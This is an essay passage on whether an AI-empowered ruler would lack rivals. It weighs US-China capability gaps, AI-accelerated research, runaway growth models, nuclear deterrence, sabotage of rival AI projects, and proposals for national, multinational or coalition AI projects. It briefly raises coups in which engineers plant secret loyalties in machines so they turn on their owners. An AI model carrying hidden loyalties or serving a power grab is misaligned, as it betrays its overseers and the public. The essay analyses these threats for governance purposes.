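### Factions and breakaway provinces

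Caplan's objection to Orwell, that ruling groups quarrel, does not depend on foreign countries. Leading communists removed Khrushchev in 1964, and Yeltsin's quarrel with Gorbachev helped end the Soviet Union. If the AI controller were a company's board or a party committee, its members would have similar quarrels. A losing faction might appeal to the public for support and offer it something in return.

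How much factional conflict the controller would face depends on how many people it needs. A single person with obedient machines could rule with few colleagues, and so with few possible factions. A group would need some way to share control of the machines. An engineer who had built secret loyalties into the machines could turn them against their owners, so Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about coups applies to the new rulers as well. A change at the top need not help anyone below, since Stalin also came to power by winning a factional struggle.

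A world state could also break up by region. Caplan finds Orwell's culturally uniform superstates hard to believe because he thinks even a totalitarian government would need centuries to erase national differences. He notes that the Soviet Union split along national lines after seven decades of propaganda, and a world state would contain many more nations. Any province that broke away and survived would become a foreign country, and people elsewhere could begin to compare their lives with its citizens'.

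Soviet republics left the union when the central government was short of money and divided over the use of force. An AI controller might have neither problem. In January 1991 Soviet troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and then stopped, partly because storming the parliament would have meant massacring the large crowds around it. Machines ordered to continue would not have had the soldiers' reasons to hesitate, so the decision would have rested with whoever gave the orders.

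## Whether such a controller would lack rivals, and whether a rival would protect people

At the end of 2026, nobody was close to controlling AI without a rival of similar strength. Three American firms had almost equally capable models, and Chinese developers trailed them by months. Someone could gain such control only if one of these leads grew very quickly, or if an agreement or a seizure of power put the leading projects under one command.

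### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. A 3-point lead is small, since Epoch AI has likened an 8-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A month later, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #195* that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were level again. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's model ahead in mathematics and Anthropic's in programming.

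But all three firms answer to one government, which could take control of them in an emergency. For the rest of the world, the gap between countries matters more. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against the three American leaders. But by Epoch AI's count, American firms have made every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

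That average covers only publicly released models. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, adds about two months to the gap because American firms often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese firms tend to release theirs quickly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the public gap might widen to nine months.

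Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reached a very different conclusion, that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has closed almost completely. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the remaining gap as 2.7 percent, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. Both conclusions can be right, since a small difference in a test score may take months to close. The number of months is probably the better measure for questions of power, because it shows how long one country has an ability that the other lacks.

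Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models shows roughly how long a firm can keep an ability to itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how well open-weight models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

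| Who trails whom | What the tests cover | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American | General ability, since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Mantell and Stewart |
| Open models behind closed | Cybersecurity, two recent models | 4 to 7 | AISI |

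In the mid-1970s, Soviet computers were about seven years behind American ones, but the Soviet Union was still a peer rival because it had thousands of nuclear warheads. A seven-month lag seems small by comparison, and the case for worrying about it depends on how much could happen in that time.

### How a small lead might grow

AI systems now help build their successors, so the developer with the best system might improve it fastest. METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks to measure this. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the team estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI.

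The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other firms' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative.

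If progress has doubled in speed, a seven-month lead now contains as much progress as a fourteen-month lead did before. The lead will grow longer only if the leader speeds up more than its followers. There was little sign of that in the public models of November 2026, since OpenAI's were level with Anthropic's after a year in which Anthropic's pace had supposedly doubled. The gap could be larger among unreleased models, which outsiders cannot compare.

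Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a route to dominance that requires no war. Over recent decades, the leading economies have grown at fairly steady rates. If machines could do all the work, including the work of building more machines, a larger economy might also grow at a faster rate. Forethought, a research group, illustrates the idea with this equation:

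Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k sets how strongly size raises growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Suppose two countries that do not trade begin with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 1/6,000. The larger country initially grows 1 percent a year and the smaller one 0.67 percent.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
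|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The numbers are invented, and the equation must fail before year 100, when it would give infinite output. Forethought admits that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much.

Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

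Copying is a more serious obstacle. A country behind the leader can copy inventions that the leader paid to develop, as Soviet computer engineers did with IBM's designs. Forethought thinks a leader could prevent this only through a large, coordinated effort that would reduce its sales abroad. The American government and its allies might do this by extending export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also do it, using obedient AI systems to run the government and cut off trade. The coup would be more dangerous, because neither voters nor rivals would constrain the group.

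American policy in 2026 gave mixed evidence on whether such a controller would lack rivals. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of a report on the economy, asks whether AI could open a gap between nations like the one industrialisation opened. It also says the administration wants dominance, partly through technology exports. Those exports would spread technology that a country would have to withhold to outgrow the others, although foreign buyers might come to depend on American suppliers.

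A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where the article also appeared as *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, disputes that copying would remain easy. The commenter argues that once AI systems did the research, no person would know the secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit. This argument holds only if the leader has a head start of months or years and the rest of the world neither attacks it nor imposes a very strong embargo.

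A company would find it harder than a country to outgrow its rivals. Forethought imagines a firm that acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots that can build copies of themselves. If this stock doubled every month, the firm would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. Forethought originally estimated that the stock would double once a year, which would give the firm about $1.7 trillion after the same nine months, but it has since come to think faster doubling more plausible. It also points out that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming most of the energy and materials in the solar system.

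RAND, the American research institute, says the disagreement is about whether AI will spread as earlier technologies did. Some expect rivals to invest, imitate and catch up. Others think a leader in AI could permanently stop them from catching up. The past examples are all of technologies that spread, but nobody has yet seen an economy in which machines do all the work, so these examples cannot rule out an exception.

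### Nuclear weapons and the threat of sabotage

A country that produced nearly everything would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. If a rival had 600 warheads, an attacker would have to destroy about 96 percent of them in a surprise strike and intercept about 96 percent of the rest to expect fewer than one to land (600 × 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.96).

AI might make that possible one day. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate missiles were already making hidden weapons easier to find and destroy. But the threatened country can respond, as Soviet engineers did when they designed countermeasures to SDI for a small fraction of the cost of a shield.

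Nuclear weapons protect a state from conquest but don't keep it from falling hopelessly behind in wealth. Because of them, an AI controller would probably dominate weaker states rather than rule the whole world. Nuclear weapons also protect rulers no matter how badly they govern, as in North Korea.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a threat better suited to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect any great power to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. The sabotage could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on a training run, and escalate to bombing the data centres if these failed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the great powers are already in this position.

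The great advantage of this threat is that a state can carry it out without destroying cities. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, and they depend on power lines. But progress in software is much harder to see than a missile silo. Even METR's team, working with Anthropic's cooperation, got quite different estimates of the speed-up there depending on how it analysed the test scores. A foreign intelligence service would not have to respect Anthropic's redactions, but it would be working from fragments. It could also be wrong, as Soviet leaders were in 1927 when they feared an invasion that nobody was preparing. A false alarm about AI could start a war, while a correct one might come too late if the leader in AI moved fast enough.

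### Why a rival might make life worse

Even if rival powers survive, they may do little to protect ordinary people. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that military and economic competition pushes societies towards whatever arrangements make them strong, because societies that refuse lose out to others. In *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* (2020) he applied the idea to AI, arguing that leaders under intense competition have a reason to sacrifice privacy, equality or any other value when it reduces competitive strength.

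For about two centuries, states often depended on ordinary people for their strength, so those people could ask for something in return. Armies needed healthy conscripts, and factories needed workers who could read. Defeat in the Crimean War helped persuade the tsar to free the serfs, and in 1918, after four years of total war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women.

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could end this bargain. They compare the danger to the "resource curse" of countries whose governments get most of their income from oil. Such a government can pay its soldiers and enrich its friends without taxing its people much, so it has little reason to educate them or listen to them. If AI produced most of the income, every government could be in that position. Norway has become rich on oil without neglecting its people, but it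 was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

Rivalry makes this worse because restraint puts a state at a disadvantage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state which kept people in jobs machines could do better would fall behind states that did not. A ruler might want to share the gains but believe that doing so would weaken his state against its rivals.

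Suppose a government with a dangerous rival has $1 billion to spend on becoming stronger. Spending it on schools, clinics and wages adds $1.3 billion to output, while spending it on machines adds $1.1 billion. Fear of the rival then gives the government a reason to look after its people. If AI changes the returns to $0.4 billion for people and $1.5 billion for machines, the same fear gives the government a reason to neglect its people. On this account, a more dangerous rival strengthens whatever incentive technology already provides. Stalin's industrialisation followed a somewhat similar logic, since he took grain from hungry villages to pay for machinery.

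AI had not reached this point by late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. People still directed the research that METR examined at Anthropic, although METR saw signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

The argument also assumes that governments help only people whose labour they need. But elected governments pay pensions to millions who will never work again, because pensioners vote. Drago and Laine's supporters can answer that voting rights have rested partly on people's power to strike, withhold taxes and refuse orders to shoot, and that rulers might ignore elections once people lost that power. The main uncertainty in the argument is whether voting rights would outlast that power. Most old democracies have survived the decline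 of mass armies and trade unions, which is mildly encouraging, but their governments still needed soldiers and taxpayers.

East Germany built the Berlin Wall because it was losing doctors and engineers. A ruler whose machines did that work would lose nothing when people left, and might be glad to see them go. People could still gain a great deal by leaving if another country admitted them, but a country that didn't need workers would have less reason to do so.

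### The case for keeping several powers

Those who want several powers to survive can point to European history. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's division into competing states protected people with unpopular ideas, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another state. Descartes lived in the Dutch Republic for twenty years, and Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris. These states also fought one another almost constantly, and some competed for shares of the slave trade.

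The Cold War helped Black Americans in their fight against segregation. Mary Dudziak shows in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) how Soviet propaganda about segregation embarrassed the American government in front of newly independent countries. When the Supreme Court was considering school segregation, the Justice Department told it that discrimination gave "grist for the Communist propaganda mills". The rivalry alone would not have ended segregation, which Black Americans had been fighting for decades, but it gave officials who had tolerated segregation a new reason to oppose it. This benchmark pressure acted on a democracy and did not depend on the Soviet Union needing anyone's labour.

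AI would not necessarily remove that kind of pressure. Governments might still care about prestige even if machines did all the work, and people would still notice shorter hospital queues in a neighbouring country. A rival power can also offer refuge, publish what a censor has banned or press for the release of prisoners, as Reagan did before the Reykjavik summit.

But a rival protects people in this way only if it treats its own people well. West Germany embarrassed East Germany because its citizens were visibly better off, and they were better off partly because their government needed their votes. If competition led every major power to neglect its citizens, people would see nothing better abroad, and having several powers would protect them little more than having one. The case for having several powers therefore depends a good deal on the domestic institutions of at least one of them.

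Having several powers can also keep one government's mistakes from affecting everyone. If one controller ruled everywhere and ruled badly, there might be no way to undo it, which is why Caplan thinks a single world government is so dangerous. But rival powers also bring a continuing risk of war, with weapons that may be faster and more numerous than those of the Cold War. That risk is a strong argument for a single authority, since deterrence has to work every time.

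### One project, a coalition or agreed pacing

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would bring the leading AI work into one secret national project. Such a project would be easier to guard against spies, and its engineers would not have to skip safety tests to beat a competing American firm. But it would end the closest rivalry, the one between American firms. The officials in charge would have sole access to the most powerful systems, one of the dangers Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of in their work on coups. China would have good reason to start its own project or sabotage the American one.

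An international project would give foreign governments less to fear. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would build the most advanced AI while its member states prohibited such work elsewhere. If it worked, no country would have to race. It would also be the closest of these schemes to Bostrom's singleton, and the quality of its rules would be the only protection against abuse. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority is a discouraging precedent. The Soviet government rejected it, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was in place.

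In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries and use its lead to win other countries over. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. The best argument for this plan is that voters, courts and newspapers constrain democracies at home, so they would need a foreign rival less than an autocracy would. But the plan would make permanent the advantage of countries that may not stay democratic.

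Forethought also suggests that the coalition itself could split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresaw this might refuse to begin, although a shared commitment to democracy could hold them together.

Amodei has since called for democracies to slow down as well, in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier." OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, according to The Indian Express, and Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Amodei thinks the safe length of any slowdown depends on the American lead over China, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible first.

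In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the researcher Zilan Qian replies that no lead will ever feel large enough. Nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how far ahead would be enough. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the US lead over China at six to nine months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his conclusion that "every month counts".

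ChinaTalk uses the same gap to argue that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. American firms have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that this should give American firms a 13-month lead, and that Chinese firms close half of that gap by training on the outputs of American models. If American firms held back their new models for six months, Chinese firms would have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

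A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if each is worth the same, one doubling is worth about 3.25 months. If American firms halved their computing power, the advantage it gives them would fall from 13 months to 9.75. Their actual lead would fall from about six and a half months to between three and five, depending on how much the copying still helped. These are loose estimates, and a second halving might eliminate the remaining lead.

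An agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development together would preserve more of the rivalry than the other proposals, much as the arms treaties of the Cold War left two superpowers in place. Each side would have to verify that the other was complying. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity more easily than they can judge an algorithm. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly they predict ordinary text. This measure would miss improvements from later stages of training, and a government would be unlikely to accept a rival's own figures.

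Equal strength would not by itself give either government a reason to treat its people well. An agreement between them on the pace of AI development might still help people by prolonging the period in which governments need human work. Meanwhile, people could use their votes and the threat of strikes to demand a legal share of the income from AI, and limits on police and military use of AI, before they lost the power to insist.
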